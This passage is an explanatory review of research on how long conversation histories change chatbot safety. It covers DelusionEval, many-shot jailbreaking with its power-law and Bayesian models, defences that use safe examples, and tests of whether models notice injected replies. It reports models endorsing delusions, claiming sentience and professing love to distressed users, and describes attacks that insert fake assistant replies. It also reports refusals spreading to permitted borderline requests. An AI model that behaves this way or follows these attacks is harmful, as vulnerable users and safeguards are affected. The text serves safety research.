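The histories discussed so far were largely artificial. *DelusionEval*, released in August 2026, uses 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each excerpt has up to 20 messages and was chosen because the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had shown at least one of 16 behaviours. Most of these behaviours are harmful, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. Two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are protective.

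For each user message in a window, the tested model reads the original conversation up to that point and writes a reply. The history for the next message contains the original chatbot's reply instead of the tested model's. GPT-5.1 judges whether each reply shows the behaviour. In earlier work by the same group, this kind of judgement matched the human majority 77.9% of the time.

The researchers tested the effect of a longer history only on GPT-5.4, adding up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. In conversations where a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies at baseline and 41.1% with 350 additional messages. It also showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often.

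The self-harm windows average about 158 words per message. At that length, 350 messages of added history would total about 55,000 words, or over 70,000 tokens, compared with about 30,000 tokens in Lee's entire conversation.

In the regression described earlier, which adjusts for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour, each 100 added messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviours, such as professing love, by about 6. They also reduced how often the model discouraged harm by about 4 percentage points, but had no clear effect on flattery or on actively helping with harm. GPT-5.4 became less likely to intervene, but showed no sign of becoming more likely to encourage suicide.

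The researchers conclude that depth has an effect beyond the accumulated replies, which goes a little too far if "depth" means length alone. The regression accounts for only one behaviour at a time, so a chatbot's earlier declarations of love, for example, could still affect whether GPT-5.4 endorses a delusion. The user also reveals more as the conversation goes on, and the regression has no separate term for that.

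The set of conversations also changes with depth, because a window counts at 350 messages only if the log contains 350 messages before it. The researchers checked delusional behaviour and the discouragement of violence on a constant set of windows, but don't show the same check for self-harm. The self-harm figures began with 40 windows from six people, so part of the 11-point increase could be due to which conversations remained.

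### Size, release date and reasoning

The main part of *DelusionEval* compares models on the short windows, without the added messages. The table shows the percentage of replies with each behaviour for some of these models.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 70.0 |
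| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, low reasoning | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, low reasoning | 19.4 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 37.4 |

Larger models were not consistently safer. The large Qwen model endorsed delusions about twice as often as the small one, but it discouraged self-harm more often. GPT-5.4 and its Mini version were nearly equal on both measures. Across all the delusional behaviours, Mini (11.2%) did slightly better than the full model (15.6%), and the even smaller Nano (18.0%) did worse than either.

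Newer models were often better, with exceptions. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, but the newer GPT-5.4 almost never did. More reasoning before each answer made little difference. For GPT-5.4, it reduced delusional behaviours overall by 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5.5-point reduction to a 0.4-point increase.

A reasoning trace from the large Qwen model suggests one reason extra thought may not help. A user wanted to travel the world telling people about the AI's "inception". Qwen wrote in its reasoning that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that it could be alive within the story. It then answered as the user's beloved.

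The ranking broadly agrees with the five-model study, in which GPT-5.2 and Claude were also much safer than GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok. But a newer model could score better in every conversation and still get worse as each one continues, as GPT-5.4 may do.

### Why GPT-5.4 got worse when GPT-5.2 got better

GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective after reading Lee's conversation, while GPT-5.4 became less protective when given more of the real conversations. One possible explanation is that safety rises early in a conversation and falls later. Nicholls and colleagues started with no history, but the *DelusionEval* baseline includes an average of nine earlier messages. Its window has 20 alternating messages, so the first test message has none before it and the last has 18. Safety could have improved within that window, in which case *DelusionEval* would have measured only the later decline.

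Some of the evidence fits. GPT-5.2 made nearly all of its gains by turn 50, and nobody tested it between turns 0 and 50, so the gains could have come within the first few messages. GPT-5.4 started from a high baseline, so it had room to fall. After 116 turns, a few of Claude's replies also began to slip back into Lee's story. The padding experiments show that a model's refusal rate can change direction as the context grows, although random tokens are a poor substitute for conversation.

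But GPT-5.2 showed no clear decline between 50 and 116 turns. The drop appears in a different model, with a much longer conversation history and narrower measures. Nicholls and colleagues averaged four protective behaviours, whereas the 41.1% figure covers only one.

The timing is uncertain too. In the 30-day experiment by Sterna and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Instant first treated the user's experiences as possible signs of illness on day 7 and did so consistently only from day 21. A 20-message window contains about ten user messages, which would not have been enough for that model to respond this way consistently. But that user's messages began mildly, and a model might detect the danger sooner when the user is already talking about suicide.

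Another explanation does not require a rise and fall. *DelusionEval* preferred windows that made sense without the earlier conversation. For the self-harm behaviours, it also required a message showing suicidal intent before the target chatbot reply. GPT-5.4's baseline input therefore probably contained much of the important evidence already. Another 350 messages would have added less information about the danger and many more examples of a chatbot behaving badly.

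Lee's history changed the meaning of the test messages more. A request for experiments to prove a theory could come from a curious person, and only the conversation shows how firmly Lee believes his theory. If this explanation is right, GPT-5.4 would become safer with Lee's history and less safe with the real ones, even if the histories were the same length.

I find the second explanation more convincing because it follows from how the researchers chose their material, while the first requires a later decline that GPT-5.2 did not show. Both could be true. The researchers could do a partial check with the existing data by comparing GPT-5.4's replies at the start of each window with those at the end. A better test would give GPT-5.4 the same final message after 0, 10, 20, 50 and 350 earlier messages. An early gain followed by a loss would appear as a peak.

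### Company, model or kind of history

Models from the same company can move in opposite directions, as GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 did with Lee's history. In the experiment by Sterna and colleagues, models from other companies also differed from their successors. Claude Sonnet 4 never treated the user's experiences as possible illness in 30 days, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on day 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did on day 26. These are differences in how models respond as a conversation develops, not context effects.

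Long conversations can also make the same model safer in some cases and less safe in others. GPT-5 Mini is the best example, because in one experiment the same version became 12.5 points less safe with one set of scripts and 10.6 points safer with the other. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, though the doubts about how offensive content was scored apply to both models.

Whether a long conversation makes a model safer or less safe therefore seems to depend on both the model and the kind of history. Saying that long conversations make GPT-4o less safe would be misleading without describing what happens in them. The model still matters a great deal, since GPT-4o Mini lost 33 points with the illegal scripts and Claude 3 Haiku lost less than 2. There is less evidence for the newest models. *DailySafe* shows that several of them respond to a warning in the history, but it did not test them with a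 user who wears down their refusals or draws them into a delusion.

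## How repeated examples in the history override training

The simplest history that makes a model less safe shows an assistant doing the same wrong thing repeatedly. Because it has no story or distressed user, researchers can count the examples and measure the effect of each one. Those measurements led to a formula for how a history changes a model's behaviour. According to that formula, a history can make a model either safer or less safe.

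### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning to change a model's behavior. A model that reads hundreds of harmful requests paired with helpful answers may go on to answer the next harmful request. Anil et al. had a model without safety training write the example exchanges, then shuffled them, formatted them as a conversation history and added a new harmful request at the end. Injecting a history requires API access, because apps such as ChatGPT don't let users insert invented replies.

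Five examples produced no harmful replies from Claude 2.0, while 256 produced them consistently. The share of harmful replies was still rising at about 70,000 tokens of history. Anil et al. also asked yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples of psychopathic answers were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B answer the same way.

A count of harmful replies is uninformative while it stays at zero, so Anil et al. also measured how probable a harmful reply was, whether or not the model gave one. They used the negative log-probability, which is 0 for a reply that is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Its average followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

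average of −log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + F

C sets the starting height of the curve, α sets how fast it falls as examples accumulate, and F is a floor that no number of examples can lower. With invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and F = 0, the harmful reply has a probability of 0.03% after one example, 1.8% after four, 14% after 16, 37% after 64 and 61% after 256. A tester who tried only four examples would rarely see the harmful reply.

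Anil et al. found curves of the same form on harmless tasks, including trivia and commonsense questions. They take this as evidence that many-shot jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, developers will struggle to remove the weakness without also damaging a model's ability to learn from examples. Size matters as well. Among models of the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones had a higher α on many tasks and so needed fewer examples. (Ordinary safety training mostly changed the starting height and left α alone.)

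A long history of one kind of misconduct does not necessarily lead a model into every other kind. Examples about discrimination alone did not get the model to help with deception, but examples from a range of other categories did.

### Newer models

The effect also appears in models released after 2023. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, repeated the personality test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The probability of the bad answer rose slowly at first, quickly as it passed 50%, then levelled off, all within 128 examples. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few examples, which fits the earlier finding about model size.

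Models that companies host themselves have resisted plain repetition better. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raised the number of examples from 32 to 256. Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of harmful replies rose from 22.0% to 39.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's reached only 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3's 12.1%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples and then fell slightly.

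*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models in these tests. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies after 0 to 12 harmful examples in the paper's text-only condition.

| Model | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.0 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5 | 43.5 | 53.1 | 61.7 |
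| Qwen3-VL-30B | 20.8 | 40.6 | 49.3 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8 | 29.2 | 35.7 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3 | 37.6 | 40.1 | 50.5 |

Zhang and colleagues altered the examples to strengthen the attack, so a dozen ordinary ones would probably have less effect. The two larger Qwen models started out safer than the smallest one but lost more over 12 examples, about 40 percentage points compared with 35.

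All the examples in that table arrived in a single message. With eight examples in one message, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful replies 53.1% of the time. When the researchers spread the eight over the turns of a conversation instead, the rate was slightly lower, at 47.1%.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) dispute the importance of the examples. They filled the context windows of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of different material. Context length predicted an attack's success better than the number of examples or their topic. In the Llama models, harmless questions with harmless answers weakened refusals at least as much as harmful examples did. Even meaningless Latin filler worked. Success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined, and then recovered near the limit of the window.

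Kim and colleagues got these results under an instruction that itself encouraged misconduct. With an ordinary safe instruction, the models mostly kept refusing, though they complied more often near the maximum length. The study shows that a long history can weaken refusals without teaching the model anything, but it doesn't rule out a role for in-context learning. An experiment on repeated examples therefore needs an equally long control history of neutral text, and most of the experiments above had none.

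### The Bayesian account

A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain it. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a curve from the assumption that a model has learned several ways of behaving and uses the context to work out which one applies. The law covers any number of these behaviors, but two are enough here, one safe and one harmful.

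Before the model reads any history, the harmful pattern has prior probability ρ and the safe pattern has 1 − ρ. Post-training has made ρ small.

Any particular exchange also has a probability P_h under the harmful pattern and P_s under the safe one. P_h is larger than P_s when the assistant helps with a crime. The likelihood ratio of the exchange is r = P_h / P_s.

Now suppose the history has n such examples, all equally informative and independent of one another. Their joint probability is P_h multiplied by itself n times under the harmful pattern, and P_s multiplied by itself n times under the safe one. Bayes' theorem weights each product by its prior. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of the harmful pattern after n examples, which are its posterior odds:

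odds after n examples = ρ / (1 − ρ) × r^n

To predict the next exchange, the model averages the two patterns according to their posterior probabilities. The probability of one more harmful exchange is then

[ρ × P_h^(n+1) + (1 − ρ) × P_s^(n+1)] / [ρ × P_h^n + (1 − ρ) × P_s^n]

This is close to P_s when there is no history, because the safe pattern has nearly all the weight, and it approaches P_h as a harmful history grows very long.

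Real models read tokens, and they may learn more from a long, detailed example than from a short one. Arora and colleagues therefore multiply n by an efficiency coefficient, K, which they estimate from the data, and raise the ratio to the power Kn. At K = 1 the model learns as much from each example as the ideal calculation does, and at K = 0.5 it needs twice as many examples. In small models the researchers trained themselves, K generally rose with the length of the examples.

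### A worked example

The two patterns are equally probable when the posterior odds reach 1. Solving for n gives

n = ln((1 − ρ) / ρ) / (K × ln r)

Suppose K = 1, the prior is 0.001 and the likelihood ratio is 1.1, so each example is only 10% more probable under the harmful pattern. The odds of the harmful pattern start at 1 to 999, and each example multiplies them by 1.1. The pattern's probability is about 10% after 50 examples, passes 50% after 73 and reaches 93% after 100. The model seems to switch abruptly, although every example has the same proportional effect on the odds.

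| Prior of the harmful pattern | Likelihood ratio | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.10 | 73 |
| 0.000001 | 1.10 | 145 |
| 0.001 | 1.05 | 142 |

Making the harmful pattern a thousand times less probable initially only doubles the number of examples needed. Reducing the ratio from 1.10 to 1.05 also roughly doubles it. Only a ratio of 1 or less would protect the model however long the conversation.

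If the ratio is below 1, each example strengthens the safe pattern. With a ratio of 0.95, 50 examples reduce the odds of the harmful pattern from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 13,000. Under this law, the history can therefore make the same model safer or less safe, depending on whether its exchanges are more typical of a safe assistant or a harmful one.

However, a shift toward safer behavior is harder to observe than a shift toward less safe behavior. A fall in the rate of misbehavior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 13,000 would not show up in any ordinary safety test. Safe examples can produce a measurable improvement only if the model already misbehaves fairly often or the history also contains harmful examples.

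### How well the law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small models trained on artificial sequences. When they fitted it to whole curves, it did about as well as the power law, with an average error of 0.0279 compared with the power law's 0.0274. When they fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law's error was 0.0493 and the power law's was 0.0621. On seven Gemma and Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. A logistic curve, which does not assume Bayesian learning, had a slightly lower average error than either law. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian learning and say they have not proved more than that.

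Regardless of fit, the Bayesian law has a practical advantage over the power law because it can describe a model with no history (n = 0), which is the baseline for every context effect. The power law gives an infinite value at n = 0.

Stronger support comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who changed the prior and the evidence separately. They altered the prior by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations. If the account is right, steering should shift the whole curve towards fewer or more examples, and its effect should add to that of the examples on a logarithmic scale. Both predictions held within a moderate range of steering strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The researchers could also predict where the model would switch.

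Bigelow and colleagues found that the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so later examples count for less. To fit their data, they had to change the simple law, which counts the hundredth example as much as the first. The results for GPT-5.4 in the table above also show later examples counting for less. If we treat the rate of harmful replies as the probability of the harmful pattern, the odds of that pattern rose 3.4-fold over the first four examples and only 2.1-fold over the next eight.

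A low prior therefore delays the switch more than the worked example suggests. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples, as the GPT-5.4 figures roughly show, and the first model still switched after 73, a model with a prior of one in a million would switch after about 290 examples instead of 145.

Chen and colleagues explain the curve differently. They argue that reading an example changes the model's computation much as a small step of training on it would, so that a harmful history acts like temporary harmful fine-tuning. Their derivation is approximate and holds only if each step is small. They also recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for one fixed harmful request. As the number of examples in the context rose from one to 16, the activations moved progressively from among those for harmful requests to among those for harmless ones.

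The two explanations may describe the same process, since a steady drift in the activations could be how a model tracks accumulating evidence. But they suggest different failures. In the Bayesian account, the model adopts a different way of behaving, while the activations suggest that it stops representing the request as harmful. Chen and colleagues showed the drift in only two dimensions, which is too little detail to decide between the two explanations.

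### Safe examples in the history

If examples count as evidence of which pattern to follow, safe ones should offset harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying the mix of harmful and safe examples while keeping the total at eight. With two harmful and six safe examples, GPT-5.4 gave harmful replies 12.2% of the time, close to its 10.8% rate with no examples. With eight harmful examples, the rate was 35.7%.

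But adding four safe examples to four harmful ones barely lowered GPT-5.4's rate, from 29.2% to 28.6%. The same addition lowered Gemini 3.5's rate more, from 37.6% to 30.1%. Safe examples seem to counteract harmful ones, but GPT-5.4's two results are hard to explain if each example has a fixed weight.

Adding eight safe examples to every request reduced successful text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.1% to 36.5%, but it also lowered the model's average score on ordinary benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.3. A version that added them only to requests of uncertain risk cut successful attacks to 24.4% and lowered the score only to 71.5. That version may also refuse the riskiest requests outright, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the examples.

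Chen and colleagues added one safe example, a harmful request followed by a refusal, at the very end of the input. Against 32 harmful examples, this cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2%. The rate stayed at about 4.2% or lower with up to 256 harmful examples. (They report the 63.5% figure for 32 examples in one place and for 64 in another.) Unnecessary refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another.

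The Bayesian law allows one example to outweigh dozens of others. Suppose the safe pattern would refuse such a request 99 times in 100 and the harmful pattern once in 100. One refusal then has a likelihood ratio (harmful to safe) of 1/99, enough to cancel 48 examples with a ratio of 1.1 each. It would not cancel 256 of them unless the later ones added very little.

The effect of position is a more serious problem for the simple law, which multiplies the likelihood ratios together and so gives the same result in any order. When Chen and colleagues put the same refusal at the start of the history, attacks still succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 42.5% when they put it in the middle. Anil et al. had found a similar effect with Claude 2.0. Refusals placed before 205 harmful examples lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%, whereas written warnings placed both before and after the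 examples lowered it to 2%.

The result for the last position is harder to interpret than it looks, because there the refusal came after the harmful request as well as after the examples. The model's scores on ordinary tasks suggest that it was still answering the original request. With the refusal in place, it got 77.8% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% without it. The refusal came before the request in both the start and middle positions, so the gap between those two suggests that recent examples have more influence.

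Even safe examples can make a model less safe. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a few such examples with two kinds of system prompt. One gave the model a role, such as "You are a safe AI assistant", and the other gave it a task, such as "Generate safe responses". With the role prompt, the examples raised the rate of safe replies by 2.0% on average. With the task prompt, they lowered it by 6.6% on average and by 21.2% in the worst case.

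Wang and colleagues explain the gain in Bayesian terms, with the examples adding evidence for the safe role. They attribute the loss to the examples drawing the model's attention away from the instruction. That is plausible, but the examples should distract from a role prompt just as much, and the theory doesn't explain why the added evidence outweighs the distraction in one case but not the other.

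### What the law cannot explain

The law doesn't explain several findings. It has no term for length, so it can't account for why filler text can weaken refusals. It also predicts that adding harmful examples will never make a model safer, but Kim and colleagues found ranges where attacks succeeded less often as the number of examples grew. In their tests, instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. A change in the prior alone would not have both effects.

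GPT-5.2 Instant is the hardest case for the law to explain because it protected Lee better after his 116-turn conversation than with no history. When the earlier chatbot fed his delusion, each reply was more typical of an unsafe assistant than a safe one, so each had a ratio above 1 and should have made the next unsafe reply more likely. If GPT-5.2 had disregarded those replies, the ratio would have been 1 and the context effect zero. A positive effect would require a ratio below 1, which doesn't fit those replies.

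The law could include a third pattern, in which the assistant goes along with a user for a while and then corrects itself. But 116 turns of uncorrected agreement would provide no evidence for that pattern over plain agreement, so its share would not grow relative to the harmful pattern's.

The gain more probably comes from Lee's messages, if the model treats them as evidence about Lee. The law doesn't account for this, because it treats the history only as evidence of how the assistant behaves. Evidence about the user doesn't always make a model more cautious, either. In a many-shot history, the user has asked for help with hundreds of harmful acts, which should make any reader wary, yet the models in these experiments mostly became more willing to help.

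## How the model's own earlier replies steer the next one

Lee's messages and the chatbot's replies probably pushed GPT-5.2 in opposite directions. *DailySafe* showed that editing a single user message can change a model's decision. In half of the paper's 60 conversation pairs, the assistant's earlier replies were bare acknowledgements, so they could hardly have steered the model. Other experiments isolate the effect of the assistant's replies.

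### How one concession leads to another

When a model partly complies with a request it should decline, that reply becomes part of the context. If the user asks again, the model is continuing a conversation in which the assistant has already complied in part, and doing so again fits the pattern. A refusal should work the same way, making the next refusal more likely.

A simple calculation shows what this loop can do. Imagine that a model concedes 5% of the time if its last reply was a refusal and 80% of the time if its last reply was a concession. If c is the share of conversations with a concession at one reply, the share at the next is

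0.05 × (1 − c) + 0.80 × c

The share of unsafe replies rises from 5% at the first reply to 15% at the fifth and 19% at the tenth, then levels off at 20%, even though the user never pushes harder. Most refusals are followed by another refusal, but unsafe replies come in runs of five on average.

If a model's earlier replies steer its next one, that would fit the decline in safety that Salmani and Lewis saw even as the simulated user's messages became safer, though they did not test the assistant's replies separately. *DelusionEval* adjusted for earlier replies only statistically. The clearest experiment on how earlier replies affect later ones used arithmetic.

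### Errors in a long calculation

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each round, the user named a word and the model added that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect in the first round. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 rounds without a mistake.

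Even a small, constant error rate makes a mistake likely in a long run. At 99% accuracy per round, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after 69 rounds. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each round separately, checking whether the model had added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell, so the models were getting worse during the run.

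Either the length of the history or the mistakes in it could have been responsible. To separate the two effects, the researchers inserted histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at round 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct, which they attribute to length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

Larger models stayed accurate over more rounds, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. After a correct history, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at round 100, but they too lost accuracy when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of mistakes is another mistake.

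Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at round 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not protect them as well, and telling them to check their answers helped only partly. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. It may also have helped that the software removed their reasoning from earlier rounds and that their new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

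This experiment tested accuracy, not values. A sum has a correct answer, which a model can recalculate without relying on what it said before, but a model talking to someone like Lee needs the conversation history to recognise the danger. Reasoning may help less in such conversations, and in *DelusionEval* it made little difference to GPT-5.4.

### Removing the assistant's replies

If earlier replies can do harm, removing them might help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. They gave Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 either the full history or one of four reduced versions. GPT-5 compared the answers for quality and for whether they stayed on topic.

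| What the model received | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the latest user message and reply before the current request | Often as good |
| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Modest loss of quality, equally on topic |
| Only the current request | Much worse |

Giving models summaries of their earlier replies, along with the latest exchange, often preserved quality with about an eighth of the context. One reason is that 36.4% of the later user messages made sense without the earlier conversation. The full replies also led models to repeat themselves, and replacing them with summaries shortened the median answer by about 25%.

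The replies in these histories came from the original chatbots, not from the models in the test. When Huang and colleagues fed each model its own replies instead, the version with placeholders often did about as well as the full history.

They also looked for context pollution, their term for an earlier reply damaging a later one. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then later asked for a different method. The model kept a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as judge, found pollution in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations. The most common problem was that a model kept following the direction of an earlier reply after the user had changed the request.

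For the three main kinds of pollution, the researchers replaced the assistant's replies with unrelated text or code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer found pollution in any of the 96 cases, so length alone can't explain it. But the test is a little circular, since an error can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there. Some of the errors might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history.

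Li and colleagues did run that check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Replacing the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.358 compared with answering again from the unchanged history. This gain is much larger than their overall average of 0.027, partly because most of the 40 conversations had originally gone badly.

The small average also combines large effects in both directions. On tasks with a simple pass or fail, removing the replies turned 303 of 595 failures into passes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Removing them helped most when the model had to call software functions (+0.223) and hurt when it had to write code (−0.133), where earlier drafts may be worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 did 0.149 worse overall without its replies.

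To find out which of the model's replies mattered, Li and colleagues replaced them one at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the same task all at once. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score. On average, 57.6% of the replies in a conversation made no difference, 31.5% did harm and 10.8% helped. How close a reply was to the end made little difference, unlike in the many-shot experiments, where the position of a safe example mattered a great deal. These figures contain some noise, since only 43 of the 60 highly influential replacements that the researchers repeated twice more gave the same kind of result every time.

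Neither study measured safety. Summaries might improve safety less than they improve quality, because a one-sentence summary of a reply that endorsed a delusion would still include the endorsement.

### Whether refusals persist

An early refusal seems to predict later ones, but it may not cause them. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), automated attacks on six models succeeded in 54.7% of conversations after five rounds, but in only 6.64% of those where the model's first reply was a refusal. The paper attributes the difference to the refusal remaining in the context. However, a model is more likely to refuse a blatant request in the first place, and it may keep refusing for the same reason.

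Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested how refusing one request affects a model's next reply. The final message was always one of 60 requests for a negative opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The model received this message alone, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, or after a more extreme request that it usually refused. The extreme request was either on a different topic or a stronger version of the final one, such as asking the model to rank every agency and call anyone who disagreed a fool. The table shows how often each model gave the opinion, in percent.

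| Model | No history | After a harmless question | After an unrelated refusal | After refusing a larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 36.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 41.2 |
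| GPT-5 Mini | 45.8 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 10.2 |

(The harmless-question figures come from a separate run, whose rates with no history differed from these by at most 2.1 points.)

An unrelated refusal made five models clearly less willing to answer, by 12 to 31 points, and made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more willing. The harmless question lowered the rate for every model, and Haiku 4.5 almost stopped giving opinions after either one. Much of the change may therefore come from having any earlier exchange, rather than from the refusal persisting. Testing a harmless question on an unrelated topic would help settle this, but Jordan did not do so.

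A second set of requests gives better evidence that refusals persist. Jordan took borderline requests from public tests, left out the plainly harmful ones, and kept those that each model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. Asking a harmless question first had little effect. An earlier refusal of an unrelated request lowered the answer rate for all five models with at least 20 such requests, by about 6 to 28 percentage points. Many of the requests came from tests of over-refusal, so the models probably should have answered some of the additional requests they refused. Even Opus 5's answer rate fell by about 17 points, although this figure is based on 30 requests with one reply each.

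Jordan suggests that a model keeps following the policy it stated when it refused. A model that declined to rank every agency because the ranking would be guesswork can still offer one opinion without contradicting itself, but a model that refused to write a set of instructions can't consistently give a shorter version of them. This would explain why all nine models answered more often after refusing a larger version of the same question than after an unrelated refusal, although the difference was negligible for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

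Opus 5 sometimes answered the extreme request in part or in full, and those cases suggest that one concession can lead to another. It gave the smaller opinion 42.3% of the time after refusing the larger request outright, but at least 97% of the time after giving some or all of the ranking. Some of that gap may come from the questions themselves, since those that drew a partial answer were perhaps easier to answer.

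A history without refusals can have the opposite effect. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gave four models 30 scenarios, each with 20 prompts that looked unsafe but weren't. Removing the earlier context generally made the models less likely to comply fully, presumably because the context showed that the requests were harmless.

### Whether a model recognises injected replies

Many of these experiments, including the one with Lee, present the model with replies it did not write as if they were its own. If a model can tell that it did not write a reply, it might not treat the reply as a precedent.

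Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions on which a model chose the same option in all seven wordings. They then inserted a fake earlier reply from the model arguing for the other option, asked for a final answer, and then asked whether anyone had tampered with the model's replies.

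Claude Opus 4.5 recognised an injected earlier reply only about 9% of the time. In another 28% of cases, it returned to its usual preference without reporting any tampering. In about 63%, it adopted the injected preference and accepted the reply as its own. It never mistook a reply it had written for an injected one.

Returning to a usual preference and recognising an injected reply seem to depend on different things. When another model reworded the injected text, Claude models recognised it as injected much more often, but they were hardly any more likely to resist it. Resistance depended on whether the text went against the model's preference. A model can therefore reject an injected concession because it conflicts with that preference, without recognising that the text came from elsewhere.

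Models are better at spotting replaced replies when asked the right question. In a further test with altered conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 at telling original replies from replacements, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Wang and colleagues just asked 14 models to continue, they almost never mentioned the replacements unprompted, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Models notice crude insertions more easily. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models usually disowned a random word that the researcher had forced into their reply.

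Replacing a model's earlier replies can change how it processes the text, even when the replacement goes unnoticed. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Each of five models was more certain of the next token when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same prompts. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. In a model whose training stages the researchers could compare, the difference first appeared with post-training.

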